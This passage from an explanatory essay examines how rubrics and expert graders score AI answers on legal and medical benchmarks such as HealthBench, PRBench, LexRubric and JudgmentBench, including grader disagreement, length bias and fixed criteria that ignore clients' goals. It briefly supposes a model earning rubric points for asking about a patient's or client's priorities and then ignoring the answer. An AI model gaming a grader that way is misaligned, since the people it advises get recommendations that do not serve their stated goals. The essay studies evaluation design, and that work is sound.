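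The two clients also differ in how precisely their lawyer must estimate the odds. The company should settle if its chance of winning is below about 47%, and few lawyers could reliably tell 47% from 50%, so a small error could reverse its decision. The client with $50,000 should settle unless her chance is above about 72%, which is far enough from 50% that a rough estimate is enough to advise her.

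So far the calculation assumes that clients care only about money. The company prefers trial by just $8,900, so it should settle if it would pay $10,000 to keep the dispute private. Delay could have the same effect: if the money from a trial came two years later, discounting it at 4% a year would reduce $128,900 to about $119,200. On the other hand, a company with the same disputed clause in hundreds of contracts might refuse a much larger offer because it wants a precedent. (A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, so it would probably need a favourable ruling on appeal.)

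The client with $50,000 might want her day in court, but a trial is justified only if she values it enough to give up about $70,500 of a guaranteed settlement. If only a win would satisfy her, she would have to value winning much more than that, because she is as likely to lose as to win. If she wants an apology, settling usually suits her better, since courts seldom order one. Her best move may then be a counter-offer, such as $110,000 and a written apology.

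Suppose a rubric for this question includes the criterion "advises rejecting the offer".

| Client | Better choice | Advice the criterion rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Has $50,000, is cautious, cares only about money | Settle | Wrong |
| Has $50,000, is cautious, would give up $80,000 for a day in court | Go to trial | Right |
| Company with $10 million, cares only about money | Go to trial | Right |
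| Company with $10 million, would pay $10,000 for privacy | Settle | Wrong |

Rewording the criterion as "advises accepting the offer" would only change which clients get bad advice. Wrong advice costs either company the equivalent of about $8,900 at most, but the cautious client loses the equivalent of $70,500 and has an even chance of being left with $30,000. Neither version of the criterion gives credit for suggesting a counter-offer.

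### What counts as a settlement "error"

A rubric writer might try to justify a fixed answer with data on how real cases end. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, studied 2,054 California civil cases reported between November 2002 and December 2005 in which settlement talks failed.

Kiser and colleagues compared each side's last offer with the result at trial or arbitration. They counted an error by the plaintiff if the award was no higher than the defendant's offer, and by the defendant if it was at least as high as the plaintiff's demand. If the award fell between the two, neither side had erred.

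Plaintiffs made errors in 61.2% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made errors in only 24.3%, but at an average cost of $1,140,000. Neither side erred in the remaining 14.5%. Earlier studies found similar rates.

These findings do not establish that plaintiffs need a push towards settling, because the study classifies decisions by how they turned out, and a good gamble can still lose. The company with $10 million in the example was right to go to trial, yet it would lose half the time, and the study would count every loss as an error.

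Weighted by the number of cases, the study's averages show that plaintiffs turned down offers of about $112,000 and went on to win about $536,000. In medical malpractice, where plaintiffs made errors 81% of the time, the average offer was about $31,000 and the average award about $235,000. Plaintiffs often lost, but as a group they won enough in the other cases to make up for it.

An individual plaintiff can't use those averages to decide whether to settle, because very large awards raise them and most plaintiffs won no more than the defendant had offered. The award figures also don't subtract what plaintiffs paid their own lawyers. A plaintiff who beat the offer by $5,000 after spending $20,000 on the trial would not count as having made an error, so in this respect the study undercounts plaintiffs' errors.

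Its other limitation is that it counts only money. Kiser and colleagues excluded cases in which an offer or award included something else, such as $10,000 plus the return of a car, and their source didn't report trials in family or probate cases. Among the cases they kept, a plaintiff who refused $50,000 because she wanted a public verdict, and then won $40,000, would count as having made a $10,000 error, even if she thought the verdict was worth the difference.

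Kiser and colleagues acknowledge such motives but consider them rare. They cite interviews with 735 lawyers, only three of whom mentioned a desire for vindication as a reason the case went to trial. This is fairly good evidence that most of the errors were not principled stands, but lawyers don't always know why a client refused an offer. The mediator Jeff Trueman adds that some lawyers whose decisions were errors by this measure would try the same cases again, because they define success differently.

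Some of the errors were probably misjudgments. When the plaintiff's lawyer was also a trained mediator, the plaintiff error rate was 48.5%, though this sample covered a longer period and those lawyers may have had different cases. Kiser and colleagues also cite a study in which lawyers' predictions of whether they would win were hardly better than chance. The 61.2% rate therefore includes bad forecasts, reasonable gambles that failed and, at least occasionally, decisions by clients who wanted something other than money. Kiser and colleagues cannot separate these cases, and they say that an "error" in their sense does not imply negligence.

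### When a lawyer should push back

A lawyer can respect a client's aims and still correct her mistaken beliefs. Suppose the client with $50,000 refuses the offer because she thinks she has a 90% chance of winning. If she were right, the trial would be worth about $210,000 to her and refusing would make sense. If the true chance is 50%, refusing would be a serious mistake by her own standards. Her lawyer should tell her so, and say how uncertain the estimate is. An answer that left her belief uncorrected should lose points, whatever she values.

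A lawyer should also challenge a plan that would defeat the client's own goal. For example, a client who most wants to keep a family dispute private may be angry enough to demand a public trial. Pointing out the conflict helps him decide which he wants more, and is part of the candid advice that Rule 2.1 requires.

Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to help a client with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, such as hiding assets from a court. Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation* similarly limits the client's authority to "lawful objectives". A rubric can safely apply this kind of limit to every client.

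Tactics are largely the lawyer's responsibility. According to the Congressional Research Service, a defence lawyer can decide which objections to raise, which jurors to select, which motions to file and which witnesses to present without the client's consent. Clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation*. Experts are well placed to write grading criteria for these matters because they can judge whether a motion was hopeless or a witness would have done more harm than good. But an apparently tactical choice can still affect something the client cares about, such as whether a relative has to testify.

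If lawyer and client cannot resolve a fundamental disagreement, either may end the relationship, although a judge can refuse permission close to trial, as McCoy's judge did. A lawyer who stays on may tell the client with $50,000, in the plainest terms, to take the $120,000 offer. If the client understands the odds and still refuses, the lawyer may not accept it for her.

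## HealthBench: what physicians disagree about when they grade answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on health questions using rubrics that physicians wrote. OpenAI also published thousands of verdicts from physicians who graded the same answers independently. They disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in more than a fifth of cases, and more often when the conversation left out information about the patient.

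### How HealthBench works

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that a model must answer. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries contributed to the benchmark. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models generated most of the conversations, and the doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for them, a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and HealthBench combines the points with the usual formula for rubric scores.

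Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, reproduce part of a rubric for grading answers to a clinician whose haemophilia patient has falling blood pressure and keeps bleeding into a joint. An answer earns 10 points if it tells the clinician in its first two sentences to call for help, and loses 10 if it never does. Fixed criteria suit a case like this because hardly any patient's priorities would justify leaving out that advice.

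OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes, including emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty ("hedging") and context seeking. Context seeking tests whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. This is close to asking what a patient values, but a model could do well on this theme by asking about the patient's age, medicines and kidney function, without learning what the patient wants.

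Most criteria apply to a single conversation. The rest, called consensus criteria, are shared between conversations, and physicians agreed beforehand on where each one is relevant. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-generated health summaries, and 6,152 (15%) of the 41,180 criteria in its sample were consensus criteria. The published physician verdicts cover only the 34 distinct consensus criteria. A criterion such as "recommends lumpectomy" would normally belong to one conversation, so the verdicts give no direct evidence about the kind of criterion that causes the most trouble in preference-sensitive decisions.

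### How often physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each made up of one conversation, one model's answer and one criterion. The physicians only had to decide whether the answer met the criterion, not which treatment they would choose. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was highest for context seeking (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), and lowest for hedging (19.2%).

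The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but chance could account for much of that agreement. They marked 77.0% of criteria as met, and two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.37, well below the 0.59 between pairs of experts on PRBench.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the verdicts comes from. If every "met" counts as 1 and every "not met" as 0, a statistical model can divide the variance among different sources.

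| Source | Share of variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some doctors are stricter than others across the board |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else about the particular case and verdict |

Strict or lenient graders are therefore a minor problem. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the criteria may not help much either, since differences between criteria explain just 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

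The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians. The statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad answers that both graders recognise. A rough calculation separates the two. When two graders disagree 22% of the time, the average variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, while the total variance is 0.18. About 61% of the variation therefore comes from physicians grading the same answer differently. Subtracting the 2.4% due to strictness leaves about 59%, so the other 23 points or so of the remainder come from differences between answers on which the graders agree.

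Even that 59% isn't all reasoned disagreement. A physician's grade may reflect a reaction she would have again next month, or she may have been tired or misread a sentence. No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't separate these. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If graders of chatbot answers are nearly as inconsistent, a good part of the disagreement comes from that inconsistency alone.

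### Missing context and medical ambiguity

The study's most useful finding comes from labels that physicians had given some conversations in a separate exercise. They recorded whether the conversation involved uncertainty that more information could reduce, for example because context was missing or a phrase was ambiguous, or only uncertainty that nobody could resolve because the medicine is unclear.

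| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds are the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of agreement, so 28.0% becomes 0.39 and 13.2% becomes 0.15. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.13 to 3.06 for missing information and 0.82 to 1.25 for medical ambiguity, so ambiguity could have a small effect in either direction. In a second set of labels, physicians also disagreed more often when information was missing, in 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough.

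A plausible explanation is that graders make different assumptions about what the user left out. Suppose someone asks only whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back, and the model recommends the usual dose. A doctor who pictures a healthy 30-year-old will consider the advice safe, but one who pictures a 75-year-old on blood thinners won't. If someone instead asks about a treatment on which the trials conflict, both doctors know that the evidence is unsettled, and an answer that explains this will satisfy both.

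The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. This is compatible with the doubled odds because physicians still agreed 72% of the time when information was missing. Also, each label covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't identify which answers or criteria the missing information affected. The comparison also doesn't hold the criterion constant. If conversations with missing information more often come with a criterion about asking for it, some of the extra disagreement may be about how much asking is enough.

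### Are the graders disagreeing about values?

Some of the assumptions graders make could well be about the patient's values. When a man with early prostate cancer hasn't stated his priorities, one doctor may assume that he most fears the cancer spreading and another that he would hate to be incontinent, and they will grade a recommendation of surgery differently. OpenAI's researchers listed differences in physicians' risk tolerance among the likely causes of disagreement. The result for medical ambiguity also fits the distinction between values and uncertain evidence, since doctors who agree that the evidence is weak can still agree on what a good answer looks like.

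But the labels cover missing information of any kind, and none is specific to conversations that leave out what the patient wants. The whole effect could come from missing clinical facts, such as the patient's kidney function.

Some evidence also suggests that values do not play a large role in these disagreements. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), whose paper *Position* argues that medical AI relies too heavily on clinicians' opinions, examined the criterion that an answer contains no factually incorrect information. Two physicians graded each of 5,105 answers on this criterion and disagreed about 1,258 of them (24.6%). That is slightly above the overall disagreement rate, even though a patient's priorities should hardly matter when judging factual accuracy.

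Stable differences between doctors would also show up in the grades. A cautious doctor might consistently demand more from an answer on emergency referrals than a relaxed colleague, while grading other criteria normally. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for such patterns, it accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variation attributed to the criterion and left the remainder unchanged. So perhaps 8% of the variation reflects doctors reading the same criterion differently, and values would be only one reason for that.

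The number of graders limits the analysis further. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement is one vote against one. An error by one physician therefore looks the same as an even split in the profession over how much risk is acceptable.

Values may explain some of the disagreement, but the study offers no evidence that they explain much. Borgohain and Mariathas propose that physicians grade the same case twice and flag answers and criteria affected by missing information. To test the role of values directly, graders would also need to see a conversation with and without the patient's stated priorities. If they disagreed less after learning that the man dreads the cancer spreading, then assumptions about values caused part of the disagreement.

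Automated graders have the same problem. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid point out that this leaves its accuracy almost unknown. On the factual accuracy criterion, the published verdicts are compatible with GPT-4.1 being right anywhere from 66.2% to 100% of the time. Developers also use HealthBench criteria to train models. Yang and colleagues condensed the criteria for one theme into 29 general ones and used them to reward answers during training, with a model deciding which criteria each answer met. If such a grader's verdicts depend on an unstated assumption that the patient is typical, training will favour advice for typical patients.

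### Agreement in Japan and China

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese healthcare, with 1,022 criteria. For each case, two physicians who had not prepared it reviewed the criteria and graded one model's answer. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, close to the rate in HealthBench. Kappa was higher than in HealthBench, at 0.51, because the verdicts were split almost evenly between "met" and "not met", which lowered the agreement expected by chance. It may also have helped that most criteria were specific to one case and that the graders had just reviewed them.

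Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, so they agreed far more about what an answer should contain than about whether a given answer contained it. PRBench's legal criteria had almost the same approval rate, but neither rate shows that experts would apply the criteria in the same way.

The Japanese study also shows how a rubric can contain hidden assumptions about the patient. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and scored 0.51, but the same answer scored 0.84 with the adapted rubric. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met the original emergency-call criterion, while 48 met the adapted one. A rubric that makes assumptions about the patient's values, rather than the patient's country, would go wrong in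 the same way, and a reviewer would find those assumptions harder to spot than a foreign phone number.

More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 for it. They attribute this contradiction to several physicians writing criteria without reconciling them. One of those physicians may have been wrong, or each may have been right about a different patient, in which case the rubric needed a conditional criterion.

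The adapted rubrics changed individual verdicts but barely changed the ranking of models. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.627, and the average was 0.451. Models did worst on context awareness, which includes asking clarifying questions, with an average of 0.379. Hisada and colleagues advise against comparing these scores with those from the original HealthBench.

Physicians showed a different pattern of disagreement on ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 unweighted criteria per case. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, make the same 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the groups' agreement on "met" and on "not met" and equals 1 if they match perfectly. Scores ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians across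 HealthBench's themes.

The low values often came from answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital, who shouldn't take a drug, or what to do at follow-up. Doctors differ on whether to give credit for advice that a sensible reader would infer. These graders are filling gaps in the answer, whereas in the ibuprofen example they filled gaps in the question. Clearer instructions on what counts as "met" could settle many of these disputes without anyone asking what the patient wants.

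ClinConsensus does recognise preferences. It gave the physicians who wrote its rubrics a bank of 73 general criteria to draw on. One is to take account of the user's circumstances, including preferences and risk tolerance, and the next is to put recommendations that fit those circumstances first. Others cover requesting more information when the user hasn't given enough, and respecting religious needs such as a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood transfusions. However, the physicians didn't have to use these criteria for every case. The cases also allow only one reply from the model, so the reply can include a question about a patient's priorities, but the model never has to act on the answer.

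### HealthBench Professional and asking about preferences

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria and 525 conversations that medical professionals started. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples came from doctors looking for weaknesses in the models.

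| Source of the answers | Score at launch |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since then.

It is unclear whether any of the 1,135 criteria give credit for asking what a patient prefers. Kaul and Khurshid classified 150 as non-clinical, a group that includes formatting and context seeking, but did not count preferences separately. The clinical criteria could also include some about preferences, since some guidelines recommend shared decision-making. Because the users are professionals, a model would usually have to ask the clinician what the patient wants.

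Kaul and Khurshid also found that about 86% of the clinical criteria rest on a passage in a guideline or similar document. Doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Outdated knowledge explains some of that gap, but Kaul and Khurshid cite a study suggesting that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own families, perhaps because they tailor the care more. A rubric built from guidelines will penalise answers based on outdated knowledge and may also penalise those that tailor care to the patient.

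Other medical benchmarks do give credit for attention to patients' preferences. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) grades whether a system respects a patient's stated preferences and involves them in choosing between alternatives, although its examples are mostly practical, such as the choice of specialist or the time of a visit. *MedConsultBench* (2026) comes closer to shared decision-making. A model reads a summary of the consultation and gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for asking about the patient's values or lifestyle, presenting more than one reasonable option, and explaining the trade-offs. The index is the average of these three scores. Like the invented prostate cancer rubric, it can give full marks to a system that asks about a patient's priorities and then ignores them, because it does not compare the recommendation with what the patient said.

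## PRBench and JudgmentBench: rubrics written by lawyers

Legal benchmarks use rubrics much like HealthBench's. PRBench, which Scale AI released in 2025, has 500 legal tasks and 600 in finance. Lawyers wrote the legal tasks, based on questions that matter in their own field or that clients ask them. In 47% of the legal tasks, the person asking is not an expert. Many tasks call for a decision and not just information. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of whether to litigate or arbitrate. That choice can depend heavily on what the client wants, since arbitration is usually private and hard to appeal, while a court judgment is public and may set a precedent.

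### PRBench's rules for writing criteria

The lawyer who writes a task also writes 10 to 30 criteria for it, each with a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding zero. Criteria worth 8 to 10 points cover what an answer needs to be adequate at all, and those worth 1 to 3 points are optional extras. At the other end, −8 to −10 is for errors that make an answer harmful or invalid. A second expert reviews and edits the work, and an automated check looks for breaches of the writing rules:

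- A criterion is correct and precise ("constructive").
- It covers exactly one aspect of the answer ("atomic").
- It is either true or false of an answer, and most readers would agree which ("objective").
- It contains all the information a grader needs ("self-contained").
- Together, the criteria cover every aspect of a perfect answer without overlapping.

These rules allow criteria that depend on a client's values but make such criteria harder to write. The table shows whether four possible criteria meet the rules for individual criteria, using the example of the client who has an offer of $120,000 and an even chance of winning $300,000 at trial.

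| Criterion | Correct | Atomic | Objective | Self-contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises accepting the offer | For some clients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends the option that fits the client's priorities | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Advises accepting the offer (the client has said she can't afford to lose) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says that accepting suits a client who can't afford to lose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

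The criterion "Advises accepting the offer" takes the least work, but it is wrong for some clients, and an automated check is unlikely to flag that. "Recommends the option that fits the client's priorities" sets the right standard, but the grader has to work out the client's priorities and which option fits them.

The last two criteria pass because the author wrote down the relevant value. One works only if the client describes her situation in the question, while the other works even if she doesn't, because the answer can explain which choice would suit which kind of client.

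Because criteria must be atomic, an author who wants to reward a model for asking about the client's priorities and then following them may split this into two criteria, one for asking and one for a particular recommendation. A model could then earn the points for asking and ignore the client's answer, as in the invented prostate cancer rubric.

Self-containment is the hardest rule to satisfy when the client would state their goals only if the model asked. PRBench grades a single answer at the end of a conversation whose user messages the author wrote in advance, so the client never replies to that answer. But about 30% of the conversations have several turns, and an author could use an earlier turn to state what the client wants. Authors already hint at the relevant jurisdiction, which Akyürek and colleagues encouraged partly to make the rubrics less subjective.

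The demand for full coverage favours the client, since a rubric that never mentions her goals omits something a perfect answer would address. But it also seems to assume that there is only one perfect answer. Suppose a rubric has 20 points of other criteria, and its author, who accepts both options, adds 8 points for advising settlement and 8 for advising trial. A consistent answer can then score at most 28/36, or 0.78. A single criterion that accepts either recommendation removes this cap, but gives credit for advice that is wrong for the client. A conditional criterion avoids both problems.

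### Facts and goals in PRBench

PRBench sorts its legal criteria into eight categories. The category for handling uncertainty includes "asking follow-up questions to clarify the facts" and explaining how the law applies to different sets of facts. If a company asks whether to litigate or arbitrate, this category clearly covers asking whether its contract has an arbitration clause, but it covers asking whether the company wants to keep the dispute private only if the client's goals count as facts.

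An author could interpret the category that broadly, or use another one, such as practical utility, but none of the eight definitions mentions a client's goals or preferences. In finance, the instruction-following category includes tailoring the answer to a "personal situation". The legal version instead mentions jurisdiction and whether the user is a lawyer.

A sample task from New Hampshire shows what lawyers wrote under these definitions. A man used a smartphone to record a police officer searching his house without a warrant. The officer arrested the man, who now faces a felony wiretapping charge. His lawyer asks for the best pretrial strategy. An answer earns 10 points if it "recommends dismissing the indictment because it violates the First Amendment", the constitutional protection of free speech.

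This criterion is sound even though it names one course of action, because nearly every defendant wants the charge dismissed and the choice of motions is largely up to the lawyer. Another criterion gives 3 points for saying that the lawyer may want to take these arguments to the prosecutor first. The client's goals would matter more at that point. If the prosecutor offered to drop the charge in return for a promise not to sue the police, some clients would accept at once, while others would want to hold the officer accountable. No criterion covers that choice or mentions what the client wants.

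The rubric also classes mentions of certain other defences, such as suppressing evidence or the right to a speedy trial, as critically detrimental. Applied literally, this would penalise an answer for explaining why those defences are weak, even though the explanation could help a client understand the recommended strategy. A single task can't establish how common such criteria are in PRBench.

### What 93.9% agreement measures

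PRBench's 93.9% approval rate comes from experts who marked "agree" or "disagree" on whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and gave a short reason. Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* describes the result as agreement on "clarity and validity".

The experts didn't have to consider whether a recommendation would suit a client with other goals, and no clients took part in the review. Showing the experts a finished criterion also made it easier for them to agree. If they had read only the question and written their own recommendations, and some had chosen litigation and others arbitration, the split would have suggested that both were acceptable.

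Many criteria could also be bad despite the high average agreement rate. PRBench's legal rubrics have about 18 criteria each, so if the 6.1% disagreement rate was similar in law and finance, reviewers disputed roughly one criterion per legal task. One criterion worth 10 points can easily reverse the ranking of two answers. Even if reviewers had objected to every criterion that imposed a lawyer's own preference, the overall agreement rate could still have been above 90%.

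Newer models do not always score higher on PRBench's legal tasks. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 leads with 61.6%, but GPT-6 Astra gets 48.4%, slightly less than the older GPT-5 Pro with 49.9%. Some of the lost points may depend on which course of action the lawyer who wrote the rubric preferred. Newer models may also leave out details that the rubrics reward, or the grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, may misjudge their answers. The leaderboard doesn't show how much each of these factors matters.

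### LexRubric: questions from real users

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese legal benchmark with 473 consultations and 176 exam-style questions. Most of the consultations came from a pool of more than 50,000 real user queries. The researchers selected queries partly for completeness and rewrote unclear ones, which probably removed some cases where the user hadn't said what they wanted.

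Legal experts wrote a reference answer and then grading criteria for each question, for a total of 12,337 criteria. The criteria fall under six dimensions: legal accuracy, reasoning and logic, completeness, clarity and structure, task compliance, and ethics and safety. About two thirds concern accuracy or reasoning. As in PRBench, no dimension is specifically about the client's goals.

LexRubric's standard for information seeking is somewhat broader than PRBench's category for uncertainty. It tests whether a model notices that key information is missing and asks for "legally relevant factual or contextual information". An expert could reasonably count a client's goals as context. Under a related standard for uncertainty, the model should ask a specific question if the answer would help, say so if the law is unsettled, and otherwise give a definite answer. Asking would help when a client hasn't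 stated their goals.

However, criteria for individual questions can favour one choice. In one consultation, someone had received repeated money transfers from a friend, Zeng, who had feelings for them. Zeng later sued, calling the money a loan, and the user asked how to defend the case. The rubric takes off 6 points if an answer advises admitting the loan in exchange for lower interest or payment in instalments.

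This is good advice for most defendants because, according to the reference answer, Zeng is unlikely to win in full. Some people would pay to end the dispute quickly or avoid facing a friend in court, but they could usually offer a settlement without admitting that the money was a loan. So the penalty is fair if it applies only to the admission. A grader who penalized any advice to settle would override a choice that could reasonably depend on the client.

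Another rubric asks whether two men in a counterfeit cigarette case committed a particular trademark crime. It gives 7 points for a clear "no" and says that a conditional conclusion doesn't count. That makes sense when the facts are known and the law is clear. A similar rule for settlement advice would penalise an answer that said when to accept and when to refuse. (In the example that Chen and colleagues print, the model's answer did include an "unless", and the grader still gave it the points.)

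LexRubric's quality control could also work against rubrics that reward asking about a client's goals. Chen and colleagues tested each rubric on small, medium and large versions of the same model, expecting the larger versions to score higher, and flagged questions where they didn't. They repaired the rubrics where they could and dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. This is a sensible way to find vague criteria, but if larger models are no better at asking what a client wants, a rubric that gives a lot of weight to asking may look defective.

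Most strong models did better on the exam questions than on the consultations. Kimi K2.6, which had the highest overall score, got 81.6% on the exams and 72.8% on the consultations. Chen and colleagues point out that consultations require a model to work out what the user intends, organise messy facts and give practical advice.

### JudgmentBench: scoring answers or comparing them

Developers are writing legal rubrics on a much larger scale. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey has over 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. It therefore matters whether adding up scores on individual criteria identifies the better answer.

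In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with a simpler method, in which a lawyer reads two answers and picks the better one. They took 30 tasks and their rubrics from an older Harvey benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three quality levels. They prompted the model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

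The 51 practising lawyers who took part had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Result | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| How often the answer meant to be better came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
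| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the three levels in the intended order, 0.5 if it swaps two neighbouring levels, and −1 if it reverses them. Random orders would average zero. A score of 0.908 would correspond to ordering 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks correctly and making one such swap in each of the rest. The rubrics scored 0.150, only slightly better than chance.

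The comparisons look much better on rank correlation than on individual choices because the correlation combines many lawyers' judgments. Each pair of levels on each task had about 17 comparisons. If each lawyer independently picks the better answer 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time.

Combining rubric scores didn't improve them as much, because answers often scored the same on a given criterion. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different quality levels one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Checking whether an answer mentions a point may not show how well it handles that point.

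### How much of the result is length?

The answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards.

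A simple model splits the original advantage into a part due to length, $L$, and a part due to everything else, $Q$. It assumes that length helps the excellent answer when it is longer and hurts it equally when it is shorter:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about two thirds of the advantage over chance is associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 5.8% to 56.5% for the remaining share. Longer answers can also contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them in other ways. Still, it would be a mistake to treat 0.908 as a measure of how well lawyers recognise legal quality.

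Yang and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. The prompts changed all six aspects of quality together, whereas a real answer may be thorough but badly reasoned. The prompts may also have left stylistic clues to the intended level of quality. Harvey's experts had written and reviewed the rubrics, but not to measure these six qualities, so different rubrics might have done better.

The definition of quality is another problem for preference-sensitive decisions. "Judgment" meant willingness to take a position, so an answer that waited to know the client's goals before recommending anything could look weaker even if it was the best advice. The tasks also leave out criminal and family law, where clients' goals can differ sharply.

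### Credit for defensible alternatives

In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) notes that comparisons recovered the intended order better than rubrics, but still recommends rubrics where a grader has to justify the result. A student can use a rubric to check what the standard was and how the examiner applied it, but has nothing specific to challenge if the examiner only states a preference for one answer over another.

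German examination law adds a requirement that would help with preference-sensitive questions. An examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. A weakly argued solution can still get a lower mark. Nagl found no study that tested whether automated graders, either rubric-based or pairwise, give credit to defensible alternatives.

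Under that principle, a lawyer writing a rubric couldn't reject arbitration just because she would have gone to court. But an exam candidate only has to show that a solution is defensible, while a client needs the one that serves her goals. If a company wants a public precedent, private arbitration may be legally sound but still bad advice. A grader would first have to accept both arbitration and litigation as defensible, then check the recommendation against what the company said it wanted.

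### Why a lawyer's preference can't replace the client's

When lawyers compare answers in pairs, nobody has to write a criterion such as "advises accepting the offer", but a lawyer can still choose the answer whose advice she prefers. If one answer recommends settling, the other recommends going to trial, and the client's goals are unknown, she has to rely on her own attitude to risk or imagine a typical client.

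Combining the judgments of many lawyers can make this worse. Suppose 67% of lawyers would prefer the answer that recommends settling. By the same arithmetic as before, a majority vote of 17 lawyers would choose it about 93% of the time, even if this client would rather go to trial. Adding more lawyers would make the result more consistent but no better for her. A model trained on those choices would learn to recommend settlement more often.

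The source of the problem would also be harder to find in a list of preferred answers, because the list doesn't show whether lawyers chose them for their legal analysis, their length or their recommendation. With a rubric, a critic can see that it gives 8 points for settling and remove that criterion.

Not every disagreement between lawyers comes from different values. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was only 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. The essays had no client whose goals could explain the professors' disagreement.

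One remedy is to tell the lawyers what the client wants before they compare the answers. Some JudgmentBench tasks include a goal, such as rewriting a contract clause to favour the client, although that is much simpler than deciding how much risk she should take. Clients could also compare the answers themselves. They know their own goals better, but they may not notice when an answer overlooks a deadline or misstates the law, and they may be impressed by length at least as easily as the lawyers were. Lawyers would therefore need to remove the legally unsound answers first, and the client would then choose between answers of similar length.

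## DLawBench: grading how a model interviews a legal client

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had models interview a simulated client and then write a legal memo, whereas PRBench and LexRubric grade a single answer. A lawyer would normally find out what the client wants in an interview, but DLawBench's grading is almost entirely about facts and law.

### From court opinion to simulated client

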